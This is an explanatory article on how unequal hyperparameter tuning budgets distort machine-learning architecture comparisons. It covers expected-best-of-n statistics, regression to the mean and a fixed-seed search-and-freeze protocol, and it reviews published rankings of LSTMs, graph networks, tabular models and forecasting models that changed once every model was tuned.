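# Hyperparameter tuning budgets in architecture comparisons: fixed-seed Bayesian search and frozen configurations

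## What an architecture comparison is meant to measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A network's architecture is its design, meaning the operations it performs and how they connect. Two well-known architectures for text and other sequences are the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary forward, and the Transformer, which relates every item to every other through an operation called attention. In an architecture comparison, researchers train two or more architectures on the same task and compare their scores. Much of the evidence for new architectures in machine learning comes from such comparisons.

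The scores depend on each architecture's settings as well as its design. Researchers must choose these settings before training begins, and searching for good ones is called tuning. If researchers tune one architecture more thoroughly than the other, it can score higher for that reason alone. The tuning budget is the number of trials or the amount of compute or time a search may use, and much of the difficulty in running a fair comparison, or in judging someone else's, comes from that budget.

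### The terms, on a small example

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 customer reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and wants to know whether an LSTM or a Transformer classifies them more accurately.

Hyperparameters are the settings chosen before training. The LSTM and the Transformer both have a learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), a dropout rate (the share of the network's units that training switches off at random, to discourage memorising) and a number of layers. Other hyperparameters apply to only one of them, such as the number of attention heads in a Transformer or whether an LSTM processes the text in both directions. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, says that the best learning rate generally depends on the architecture, so a value that suits the LSTM may be a poor one for the Transformer.

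A configuration is one complete set of values, such as a Transformer with two layers, four heads, a learning rate of 0.001 and a dropout rate of 0.1. The search space is the set of ranges and options from which configurations may come. A trial consists of training and scoring one configuration. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, write the score as a function f(λ) of the configuration λ. Nobody has a usable formula for f, so finding the score of a configuration requires a full training run, which makes tuning slow. Their example is an image network, ResNet-50, that takes more than two hours to train on a small standard dataset with one rented cloud machine. Twenty such trials, run one after another, would take more than 40 hours.

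The researcher also splits the reviews, say into 7,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. The researcher trains the weights on the first group, uses the second to score the trials and pick a configuration, and leaves the test set unused until every choice is final. Picking the configuration that scores best on some data partly fits the choice to the quirks of those data, so the winning score overestimates how well the model will do on new reviews. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), tuning on the test set instead of the validation set changed the rank of 18 of 40 models.

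### Three meanings of "better"

Google also points out that choosing an architecture means choosing a set of models, one for each setting of the hyperparameters. Because a set has no single score, anyone who writes that the Transformer is better than the LSTM has reduced each set to one number, knowingly or not. There are three common ways of doing this.

The fixed-configuration score is what a network achieves at one given configuration, such as the default in a published code base. The best possible score is what it would achieve with unlimited tuning over its search space. The expected score at a budget is the average result of repeating a stated tuning procedure in full many times, each time with the same stated budget.

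An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose each architecture has ten possible configurations. The LSTM reaches 86% accuracy with five of them and 84% with the other five. The Transformer reaches 90% with one and 80% with the other nine. The researcher tunes each architecture by random search, drawing one of its ten configurations at random in each trial (repeats allowed), then keeps the best. For simplicity, assume that validation always identifies the better configuration.

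The chance that *n* trials all miss the Transformer's one good configuration is 0.9ⁿ, so its expected score is 90 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ. The same reasoning gives 86 − 2 × 0.5ⁿ for the LSTM.

| What "better" refers to | LSTM | Transformer | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the default configurations (here an 86 and an 80) | 86.0 | 80.0 | LSTM |
| Best possible score | 86.0 | 90.0 | Transformer |
| Expected score after 5 trials | 85.9 | 84.1 | LSTM |
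| Expected score after 20 trials | 86.0 | 88.8 | Transformer |

The lead changes hands between the eighth and the ninth trial. Nothing about either network differs from row to row.

In real comparisons too, the ranking of two models can reverse as the tuning budget grows. In *Show Your Work*, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) ran 50 random trials each for logistic regression, a simple classifier, and a convolutional neural network. The task was to grade the sentiment of sentences from film reviews on a five-step scale. Logistic regression had the higher expected validation accuracy below about ten trials, and the network did with more. A researcher who spent five trials on each model and another who spent fifty would have published opposite conclusions, with no error in either's arithmetic. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues,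 2019) explains how such reversals arise with optimisers, the rules by which training updates the weights. One optimiser may have a very good optimum in a narrow valley of its search space, and another a slightly worse optimum in a broad valley. A short search will usually miss the narrow valley, so a long search favours the first optimiser.

### Which of the three an experiment can estimate

A researcher can measure a fixed-configuration score by training at that configuration a few times. Comparing two such scores shows which configuration did better, but that doesn't establish which architecture is better. In the invented example, pairing the LSTM's 86 with the Transformer's 80 puts the LSTM six points ahead, while pairing the LSTM's 84 with the Transformer's 90 puts the Transformer six points ahead. Training both networks with identical settings does not make the comparison controlled,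 because a shared learning rate favours whichever architecture that value happens to suit. Google's guide uses the term "nuisance hyperparameters" for settings that a researcher has to optimise separately for each architecture before the comparison means anything, and its standard example is the learning rate.

For someone choosing between two released code bases to run unmodified, the fixed default configurations are the right thing to compare, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a methods guide, also acknowledges. But the scores need to be labelled as default scores. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, reports default error and tuned error separately for eight conventional algorithms, along with the error of tuned models combined into an ensemble. Tuning consistently helped, so a reader who judged those algorithms by their default error would underrate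 them.

The best score an architecture can reach within its search space is a property of the architecture, and there are good reasons to want to measure it. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* allows this for a new method whose hyperparameters nobody understands yet, because if the method fails even with near-optimal settings, the fault probably lies in the method. But a finite search can only estimate the best score. The search may miss the best configuration, which lowers the estimate. Scores are also noisy, and the highest of many tends to be a lucky one, which raises the estimate if the researcher reports that same score. There is no general way to know how large each error is.

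Of the two quantities that describe an architecture over its whole search space, an experiment can directly estimate only the expected score at a given tuning budget. A researcher runs the procedure, records the score of the result, repeats this with fresh randomness, and averages the scores. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this by treating the hyperparameter search and the training run that follows it as one pipeline. It defines the pipeline's performance as an average over every source of chance, including the draw of the data, the starting weights and the search itself. The paper also notes that repeating the full pipeline many times takes more compute than most researchers have, so in practice people run the search once and get a single sample from the distribution of scores.

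This choice also makes the tuning procedure part of what the experiment compares. "The Transformer beats the LSTM" becomes shorthand for "the Transformer, searched over this space by this method for this many trials, beats the LSTM searched the same way". *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) shows why these details are necessary. It compares two plausible search spaces for one optimiser, AdamW, with the narrower space entirely inside the broader. With unlimited tuning, the broad space could never do worse, since it contains everything in the narrow one. But with 20 trials, the narrow space gave better validation results on all eight combinations of network and dataset. For ResNet-50 on the ImageNet image dataset, the median error was 23.3% with the narrow space and 24.3% with the broad one. An experimenter who presented the two searches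 as different methods could have wrongly concluded that one method was better.

Some researchers include hyperparameter selection in their definition of a method. Teja S and colleagues define an optimiser as an update rule together with a probability distribution from which to draw its hyperparameters. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) sets a standard called algorithm completeness, which a method meets when a user can run it without specifying any hyperparameters. Building the tuning into the method is one way to meet it. Franceschi and colleagues ask for less. They want researchers to publish the search algorithm, its resource limits and the search space, because without these a reader cannot tell which expected score a paper has estimated.

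When a ranking of architectures depends on the tuning budget, scores at one budget give only part of the comparison. This is a reason to report scores at several budgets where the data allow it, as Card and colleagues recommend. Reporting a single number without its budget doesn't solve the problem, since that number depended on a budget too. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023), a paper on the statistics of tuning, defines the goal of evaluation as finding the best model for the tuning budget, and requires one fixed tuning algorithm for all the models in a fair comparison.

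### Tuning effort as a confound

A confound is a factor that changes together with the one under study, so that nobody can tell which of them produced the difference. In architecture comparisons the usual confound is tuning effort. Take the invented networks again, and a team that has just designed the Transformer. The team tries 60 configurations of it and runs the LSTM once, at a configuration drawn at random. These are the expected scores, with the two combinations the team never ran included:

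| | 1 trial | 60 trials |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85 | 86 |
| Transformer | 81 | 90 |

The team reports 90 against 85, a lead of five points for the Transformer. With equal long searches, the lead would have been four points. With one trial each, the Transformer would have been four points behind, and the extra tuning would account for more than the entire reported lead. Both accounts fit the published scores equally well, because architecture and tuning effort changed together. Retraining each network a hundred times or using a larger test set would reduce noise, but it would not supply the scores for the two missing combinations of architecture and tuning effort.

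This happens without bad faith. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes what it calls the designer's curse, in which inventors spend months adjusting their own method, know how to get the best from it, and lack the time and knowledge to do the same for its rivals. In *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, Saidd (2026) finds the same pattern in forecasting research, where papers have introduced architectures with custom-tuned configurations and run the competitors on default or unspecified settings. The effect on scores varies greatly from case to case and is sometimes large enough to reverse a ranking.

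An architecture comparison should give every network the same tuning effort. Some networks will still end up closer to their best scores than others, since one may need eight trials to get close and another eighty. That difference is a property of the network and its search space, and the expected score at a given budget should reflect it.

### The protocol in outline

The usual procedure has five steps:

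1. Give every architecture the same tuning budget.
2. Search each architecture's space with the same automated method, starting its random generator from a recorded number (the seed).
3. Freeze the configuration with the best validation score; nobody retunes after this.
4. Train each frozen configuration afresh with several new seeds.
5. Score the resulting networks on the test set, once, and compare.

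Published protocols follow this outline but use quite different numbers. *GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that analyse satellite and aerial images, allows at most 16 trials per dataset, with selection on the validation set only, and then requires five repeated training runs of the chosen configuration before the test score. Saidd gives each of nine forecasting architectures five trials per search and retrains with three seeds. The *GEO-Bench-2* limit is a maximum, so one entrant may search less than another, while Saidd's fixed count ensures that every architecture gets the same number of trials.

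## How extra tuning makes an ordinary model look better

The result of a search is the best score found, so an extra trial can raise it but never lower it. The architecture that gets more trials will therefore tend to score higher, even if it is no better than the other.

Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, isolated this effect by comparing a family of networks with itself. They trained 25,000 ResNet image classifiers with randomly chosen depths and widths, then compared the lowest error in a random sample of 100 networks with the lowest in a sample of 1,000. Over 5,000 repetitions, the larger sample had the lower error 90% of the time, often by a large margin.

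We can get almost the same figure by counting. If 1,100 trials are independent and drawn from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the best is among the 1,000 is 1,000/1,100, or 91%. By the same reasoning, a team that gives its own network 100 trials and an identical rival five will get the best result from its own network about 95% of the time.

### The expected best of *n* trials

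How large the lead will be depends on how widely the scores spread. Suppose that trial scores are independent draws from one distribution, and let F(v) be the chance that a single trial scores v or less. The best of *n* trials is at or below v only if all *n* of them are, which has probability F(v)ⁿ. That probability shrinks as *n* grows, so high values of the best score become more likely. Averaging over this distribution gives the expected best:

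E(best of n) = ∫ v · n · F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(v) dv

Here f is the density that belongs to F. For the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral in a more general form. It needs a numerical solution, and the results look like this:

| Trials | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
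| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

For other values of *n*, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which matches the table to within 0.01 from five trials upwards. Early trials add much more than late ones, with a gain of 0.38 standard deviations from five trials to ten but only 0.26 from 50 to 100.

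Suppose architecture B is truly better than architecture A. B's average configuration scores half a point higher, and each architecture's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. With equal budgets of any size, B's best score is half a point higher on average. But if A's inventors give A 100 trials and B five, A's expected best score is 2.51 points above A's mean, while B's is 0.5 + 1.16 = 1.66 points above A's mean, so A appears to lead by about 0.85 points. A would come out ahead in roughly 85% of such experiments, and B would need 28 trials to match A on average.

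A win by the less-tuned model is more informative than a win by the more-tuned one, which could be due to the extra tuning. As Dodge and colleagues point out in *Show Your Work*, if the model with the smaller budget wins, giving it a larger budget would not change the conclusion.

### Quality and luck in a winning score

Training the same configuration twice usually gives two different scores, because the training seed, which sets the starting weights, the data order and the dropout, changes between runs. The validation set is also a finite sample that happens to suit some configurations better than others. A trial's score is therefore the configuration's quality (its average score over many fresh runs on fresh data) plus noise.

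Suppose in the example that quality varies across configurations with a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. If the two are independent, their variances add to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the total standard deviation is still one point. The best of 100 trials still looks 2.51 points above average. But if the researcher retrains that configuration and scores it on new data, it will average only about 1.6 points above.

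The search picks the configuration with the highest sum of quality and noise, and a high sum usually has some of both. On a fresh run, the configuration keeps its quality but gets new noise, which is zero on average. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the share of the lead that remains on average equals quality's share of the variance. Here that share is 0.64, so about 1.6 of the 2.51 points remain and the other 0.9 were luck. This effect is called regression to the mean.

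Retraining both winners and testing them on fresh data removes the luck from their scores, but A still leads. A's winner keeps about 1.60 points and B's keeps 0.5 + 0.64 × 1.16 = 1.24, so A's lead falls from 0.85 to 0.36. The remaining gap is a real difference between the two configurations, because 100 trials found a better one for A than five trials did for B. Only an equal tuning budget would remove that advantage. With 100 trials each, B would lead by half a point, so the gap is not evidence for A's architecture.

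The data also have to be fresh. Retraining with a new seed and scoring on the old validation set removes the noise of the training run, but the same configuration will still benefit from the quirks of that validation set. In bad cases, a longer search leads to overtuning, where the selected configuration does worse on unseen data than one tried earlier.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. If ten options are all worth nothing and each is estimated with a standard error of one, the winner will appear to be worth 1.54 on average. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation results confirms that the expected gap between the winner's estimated and true value shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Similarly, the more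 tuned configurations differ in true quality, the more of the winner's lead is real.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, measured the noise from training seeds by retraining eight configurations of ResNet18 128 times each. The configurations came from across the range of a random search. The scores for each configuration except the worst closely followed a normal distribution. The standard deviation was about 0.12 percentage points of error for good configurations and larger for poor ones. Configurations in a broad random search differ by far more than 0.12 points, so most of the gain from its early trials is probably real. Differences among the best configurations can be as small as the noise, in which case chance determines which one scores highest.

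In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) built this uncertainty into the score they reported. They redrew every trial's validation score many times from a normal distribution with that trial's standard error. They then averaged the trials' test scores, weighting each by how often its trial ranked first in the redraws. This average depends less on which of several nearly tied trials happened to win, but it accounts only for noise from the finite validation set, because their standard errors did not come from repeated training.

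### Estimating the expected best from trials already run

Researchers who use random search do not have to assume a normal distribution, because they can estimate the expected best from the scores they already have. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues call the result expected validation performance. Suppose a search has run N trials, and sort their scores from lowest to highest as v₁, v₂, …, v_N. The share of trials that scored vᵢ or less is i/N, which serves as the estimate of F(vᵢ). The chance that the best of *n* trials equals vᵢ is then (i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ, and the estimate is

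Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ], summed over i = 1 to N.

Computing the expected best score among *n* trials for every *n* from 1 to N, the number of trials already run, gives a curve of score against budget without any further training. At *n* = 1 the curve equals the average score, and it never rises above the best score observed. Dodge and colleagues make no claims about budgets larger than N.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average for every budget above one trial, provided the scores vary. The formula is based on drawing *n* trials from the N observed ones with repeats allowed, and a repeated trial adds no new chance of a high score. Their correction averages over sets of *n* different trials, which changes the weight on vᵢ to C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items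 from a.

Five trials with invented scores of 80, 82, 83, 86 and 90 show the difference:

| Budget *n* | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| 2 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| 3 | 87.2 | 88.1 |
| 5 | 88.4 | 90.0 |

The bias can reverse a ranking. Tang and colleagues fitted smooth distributions to the real tuning results of an LSTM and a simpler feed-forward network, both trained to classify news documents. They could draw unlimited scores from these distributions, so they knew the true expected best score at every budget. The LSTM's was higher at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, but the original formula, applied to samples of 25 trials, gave the simpler network the higher estimate on average. For score distributions of the same shape, the bias is proportional to their spread, so it is largest for models whose results vary widely.

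Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, who wrote *Show Your Work*, replied a year later in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They accepted the proof but argued that bias is only part of an estimate's error. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. In their simulation with 30 trials, the corrected estimate had the largest variance and the original had the smallest mean squared error. A third estimator, which they introduced for comparison, had the smallest variance but the most bias.

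Dodge and colleagues also ran 100 real trials each for a convolutional network and a simpler linear text classifier. With all 100 trials, every estimator put the convolutional network ahead at every budget. They then drew smaller samples of 15 to 30 trials from these results, 50,000 times for each size, and estimated the expected best score at a budget equal to the sample size. The corrected estimate put the wrong model ahead more often than either of the others, and they recommend the original formula.

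This test was a hard case for the correction because when *n* equals N, the corrected estimate is the highest score observed, as the last row of the table shows, and a single highest score is noisy. The two formulas give similar estimates when N is much larger than *n*, and in the data of Dodge and colleagues all three estimators gave very similar curves at 100 trials. To estimate the expected score at 20 trials, a researcher should run considerably more than 20.

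*Show Your Work with Confidence* uses the same news-classification results to examine how many trials the LSTM needs to overtake the simpler network. In one sample of 25 trials per model, the LSTM overtook it after 20 trials under the original formula and after 13 under the corrected one. In another sample of 25, the LSTM never overtook it under either formula. The particular trials sampled affected the result more than the choice of formula did, and neither curve showed this.

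The usual way to add missing error bars is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed trials to see how much the estimate moves. It fails here because no resample can contain a score higher than the best one observed. Tang and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20, even with 50 trials to resample. *Show Your Work with Confidence* instead derives confidence bands from limits on F. At 80% confidence, these bands require about 6.25 trials per unit of budget, so 50 trials are enough for budgets of up to eight. The paper also recommends plotting the median best score instead of the mean. The median is easy to interpret even when the distribution is lopsided, because half of all searches do better and half do worse.

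### The chance of finding a good configuration

A different question is whether a search is long enough to have found a good configuration at all. If a random trial lands in the top fraction p of the search space with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p, and the chance that at least one of T independent trials lands there is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

The chance of finding at least one configuration in the top 5% is 23% with five trials, 64% with 20 and 95% with 60. In the example of A and B, B's five trials have a 77% chance of missing B's top 5%, while A's 100 trials will almost certainly reach A's.

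The number of hyperparameters does not appear in the formula. Bergstra and Bengio give a related reason why random search works well with many hyperparameters, which is that usually only a few matter for a given dataset, and random trials cover those few as well as if the others were not being searched. The trials are also independent, so a researcher can add more later or drop those that crashed.

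The formula does not guarantee a good score, because the top 5% is relative to the search space and gets worse if the researcher adds poor options. The search may also fail to select a trial in the top 5%, since a weaker configuration may score higher by chance.

### Where the model of independent normal scores fails

Real scores have an upper limit, so a normal distribution, which has none, can overestimate the best score from many trials. The invented LSTM of the previous section scored 86% with half of its configurations and 84% with the other half, so its mean is 85% and its standard deviation is 1 point. The normal table gives 87.5% for the best of 100 trials, but no configuration of that LSTM scores above 86%.

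Lourie and colleagues studied how close random search gets to the best possible loss, using 1,024 random configurations in each of three settings: a small language model, a pretrained text model called DeBERTaV3, and ResNet18. Leaving noise aside, the chance that a random configuration comes within δ of the best possible loss is proportional to δ^(γ/2), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. With normal noise added, this form fitted the best 34% to 57% of the configurations, depending on the setting. It implies that after n trials, the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss is proportional to n^(−2/γ). They estimated γ at 2 for three image networks, so doubling the number of trials halves the remaining gap. For two versions of DeBERTa they estimated γ at 1, so doubling the trials cuts the gap to a quarter.

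As a search goes on, the true quality of its best configuration levels off, but the largest noise value among its trials keeps growing without limit, so late improvements are increasingly due to luck. The fixed share of 0.64 in the earlier example therefore overstates how much of a very long search's improvement is real.

Scores are also skewed. Radosavovic and colleagues found that the distribution of network errors has a long tail of poor networks and only a small group of very good ones. Failed runs with an excessive learning rate create a similar tail in a hyperparameter search. They increase the standard deviation without making high scores more likely, so multiplying it by 2.51 can greatly overstate the gain from 100 trials.

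The assumption of independence fails for every adaptive search, including the Bayesian methods in the usual protocol. These methods use earlier scores to choose each new configuration, so later trials tend to be better than early ones. Extra trials still favour whichever model gets them, because the best score so far cannot fall. But the expected-validation-performance formulas treat all N scores as interchangeable, so applying them to the scores of a 100-trial adaptive search will usually overstate what a five-trial search would have found. The top-fraction formula does not apply either. *Show Your Work with Confidence* names the independence assumption as its main limitation. It notes that Hyperband, a variant of random search that stops weak trials early, can satisfy the assumption if the researcher fixes the stopping thresholds in advance. For a Bayesian search, the researcher has to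 repeat the whole search with fresh randomness, which takes a lot of compute.

Regression to the mean also affects adaptive searches. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompt searches for language models, where the tuner scores candidate prompts on benchmark questions and keeps the best. They distinguish the winner's observed score from the score that the whole search procedure, run at a given budget, would achieve on new questions. Their method freezes a shortlist of candidates when the search ends, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In tests with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the winners' observed scores could be too high, and correcting for this could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

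## Published rankings that changed when every model was tuned

Since 2017, several teams have tested whether unequal tuning distorts real comparisons by tuning every model in a published ranking with similar care, and the order has often changed. Two position papers gave early warnings in 2018. Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, criticised papers that credit a new architecture with gains that came from tuning. Sculley and colleagues, in *Winner's Curse?*, argued that experimental rigour had not kept up with the pace of new results.

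### Recurrent language models

Before Transformers, the leading neural language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM (1997), the standard baseline. By 2017, two newer designs had better published scores than the LSTM. The recurrent highway network (RHN) updates its running summary of the text several times per word, and the NAS cell came from an automated search through thousands of candidate designs. The usual score, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model would have to choose from when guessing the next one, so lower is better.

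Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retuned all three designs with Vizier, Google's Bayesian tuning service. They searched six or seven hyperparameters per model, mostly dropout rates and the learning rate. On the two corpora of words, they compared networks with the same number of weights, either 10 million or 24 million, so that none could win by being larger. They did not fix the number of trials. Instead they ran the searches until the scores seemed to stop improving, and the search for a four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials. These are the test perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus:

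| | Best earlier result | Retuned, 24 million weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million weights) | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS cell | 62.4 (54 million) | 59.7 | 2.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first because it had the most room to improve. Melis and colleagues think the inventors of the RHN had probably already tuned it more extensively, which they call nearly unavoidable while developing a model. The NAS cell's inventors had run their own grid search, so it also had little room to improve.

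Melis and colleagues retrained the best configurations with new training seeds to see how much of this could be luck. The noise was equivalent to about 0.4 points of perplexity on the Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2, and they concluded that a gap of 1.0 between two models is reliable. The LSTM's lead over the RHN is much larger than that on both corpora (58.3 against 62.2, and 65.9 against 75.6).

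The LSTM's lead over the NAS cell on the Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2 is less secure than its lead over the RHN, because Melis and colleagues searched LSTMs with one, two and four layers but the NAS cell with only one. When both had one layer, they were about level on the Penn Treebank, with perplexities of 59.5 for the LSTM and 59.7 for the NAS cell (lower is better). On Wikitext-2 the one-layer LSTM still led, by 65.9 to 69.8. The RHN was also searched at only one depth, but the LSTM beat it on both corpora at all three of the LSTM's depths. On a third dataset, of character-level Wikipedia text, the LSTM and the RHN were level and the NAS cell was slightly behind.

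The same experiments show how much reusing settings from another corpus can worsen results. Earlier papers had reported Wikitext-2 results with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank. A one-layer LSTM with 24 million weights scored 76.3 with those settings, and 65.9 when Melis and colleagues tuned it on Wikitext-2. That 10.4-point difference is larger than any gap between the three retuned architectures at the same size, on either corpus.

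*Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), published a month later, independently reached a similar result. With better regularisation (dropout and similar methods), an ordinary LSTM beat the best published perplexity by about one point on the Penn Treebank and 0.1 on Wikitext-2. A follow-up, *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018), again found that well-tuned baselines can compete with the best newer models. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language modelling, so the 2017 ranking is now of historical interest.

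### Image classifiers trained on few examples

Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021), in *Tune It or Don't Use It*, tested eight methods for learning from small sets of images, all published between 2017 and 2021. Some change the network's layers and others change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The baseline was an ordinary network trained with standard cross-entropy loss. They ran every method on six datasets, including photographs of birds, satellite images and medieval handwriting, and used the same underlying network for all methods on a given dataset.

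Each method got 100 trials per dataset, or 250 on the two datasets with the smallest images. The search algorithm stopped weak trials early. Brigato and colleagues then trained each chosen configuration ten times and scored it on a separate test set. The baseline averaged 67.9% accuracy across the six datasets. Seven of the eight methods scored lower, and the best of those seven reached 64.9%. The eighth, Harmonic Networks, which builds its filters from a fixed set of wave patterns, averaged 68.7%.

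Three of the methods had published results from a setup similar enough to compare with the new results. The table shows each method's lead, which is its accuracy minus the baseline's, in percentage points. The published leads are approximate because the 2021 paper rounds its comparisons with earlier scores and the images differ slightly between studies.

| Method | Images (50 per class) | Published lead | Lead after tuning both |
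|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks | CIFAR-10 | about 8 | −4.0 |
| Harmonic Networks | CIFAR-10 | about 6 | −1.7 |
| Full Convolution | ImageNet | about 5 | −8.4 |

Nearly all of the change came from the baseline. Its accuracy rose by 6 to 19 points over the published figures, while two of the three methods fell by about 0.5 and 2 points and the third rose by about 5. Learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) can account for much of this. On the small CIFAR-10 set, the baseline reached about 46% with common default values and about 58% with the best values. The best values were close to a region where training failed altogether, so a cautious manual search could easily have missed them.

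Some choices in this study may have favoured the baseline by lowering the accuracy of individual methods. Brigato and colleagues set the number of trials after preliminary experiments with the baseline alone, and methods with extra hyperparameters had to search a larger space in the same number of trials. For one method, they left out three custom loss functions because they could not work out the correct implementation from the original paper. These choices do not affect the finding that the published baselines were far too weak.

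### Graphs and tables

*Where Did the Gap Go?* (Tönshoff and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a benchmark of graphs, which are sets of linked items such as atoms or web pages. Graph Transformers had seemed to beat message-passing networks, an older and simpler design in which linked items exchange information. Basic hyperparameter tuning shrank the gap and closed it on several datasets. Luo and colleagues reported that classic graph networks were similarly competitive at classifying the items in a graph in 2024, and on tasks about whole graphs in 2025.

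Researchers disagree about whether neural networks or gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, work better on tables of data. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) reports that the trees do. Its random searches also showed that the learning rate was by far the most important hyperparameter for both families, and that researchers should probably tune it separately for each dataset.

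Zabërgja, Kadra and Grabocka (2024), in *Tabular Data*, argued that the tree and neural network camps disagreed because they had used different search budgets. They tuned seven methods with TPE, a Bayesian search method, for up to 100 trials or 23 hours on each of 68 classification datasets. An earlier study that favoured trees had used random search with at most 30 configurations. Their own results also favoured trees after 30 trials, when CatBoost, a tree method, ranked ahead of ResNet, a simple neural network with shortcut connections. After 100 trials, ResNet was ahead. The neural networks needed more trials to get close to their best scores, so a short search put them at a disadvantage.

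The reversal is real but small. After 100 trials, the differences in rank between CatBoost, ResNet and four other methods were not statistically significant. The order also depends on the measure, since ResNet had the better average rank but CatBoost had the highest average score (0.934 against 0.928, on a scale where 1 is perfect). ResNeXt, which the researchers had adapted from an image network and tuned with a search space they wrote themselves, ranked first and was ahead of CatBoost even after 30 trials. The evidence supports a tie between the best trees and the best networks, and shows that a budget of 30 trials could make the tie look like a win for trees.

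With default settings, XGBoost, another tree method, was significantly worse than the four leading methods, but after tuning the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Long-term forecasting

Four years after the image study, Brigato ran a similar check with another group on long-term time-series forecasting, where models predict hundreds of future values of quantities such as electricity use or temperature. New architectures in this field had regularly beaten their predecessors. In its own paper, PatchTST, a Transformer that reads a series in short segments, had the lowest error in 87.5% of the settings tested. TimeMixer, a later network without attention, had the lowest error in 93.8% of settings when every model used the same hyperparameters and in 81.2% when the researchers searched for each model's hyperparameters.

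Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, retrained five of these leading models on 14 datasets. Each model got 40 TPE trials that varied input length, network width and depth, and learning rate, with weak trials stopped early. They trained the chosen configurations with three seeds. If the five models were equally good, each would have an average rank of 3. The average ranks by squared error were 2.93 for three of the models, 3.00 for TimeMixer and 3.21 for DLinear, a deliberately simple linear model. Where comparison was possible, their scores were similar to or better than the best in the original papers, so poor tuning probably does not explain the close ranks.

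The apparent winner changed with small changes to the evaluation:

- With all 14 datasets, iTransformer, a Transformer that applies attention across the variables of a series, had an average error of 0.57, and the next best model had 0.71. Without one dataset of brain signals, its lead shrank to 0.48 against 0.49.
- On a subset of six datasets, with forecasts at four distances into the future, leaving out one distance at a time produced three different winners. One of them was DLinear.

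Brigato and colleagues changed the datasets as well as the tuning, so their results alone cannot show how much of the old ranking was due to tuning. An earlier comparison that they describe is more direct. The benchmark TSLib ranks models both with one shared set of hyperparameters and with a search for each model:

| Average squared error in TSLib | Shared hyperparameters | Search for each model |
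|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.342 | 0.317 |
| N-BEATS | 0.371 | 0.313 |
| PatchTST | 0.373 | 0.305 |

The search reversed the order of the three models. TSLib gives few details of its search, so it is unclear whether the budgets were equal, but the shared settings clearly suited iTransformer better than the other two. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes a similar problem with the lookback window, the stretch of past data that a model receives. Most comparisons use a window of 96 time steps, which may favor some architectures over others.

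One result from Brigato and colleagues shows that a frozen configuration can fail in final training even if it did well during the search. On a dataset of exchange rates, TimeMixer's average squared error over three seeds was 33,705, while its best was 1.40, because at least one training run had failed to converge.

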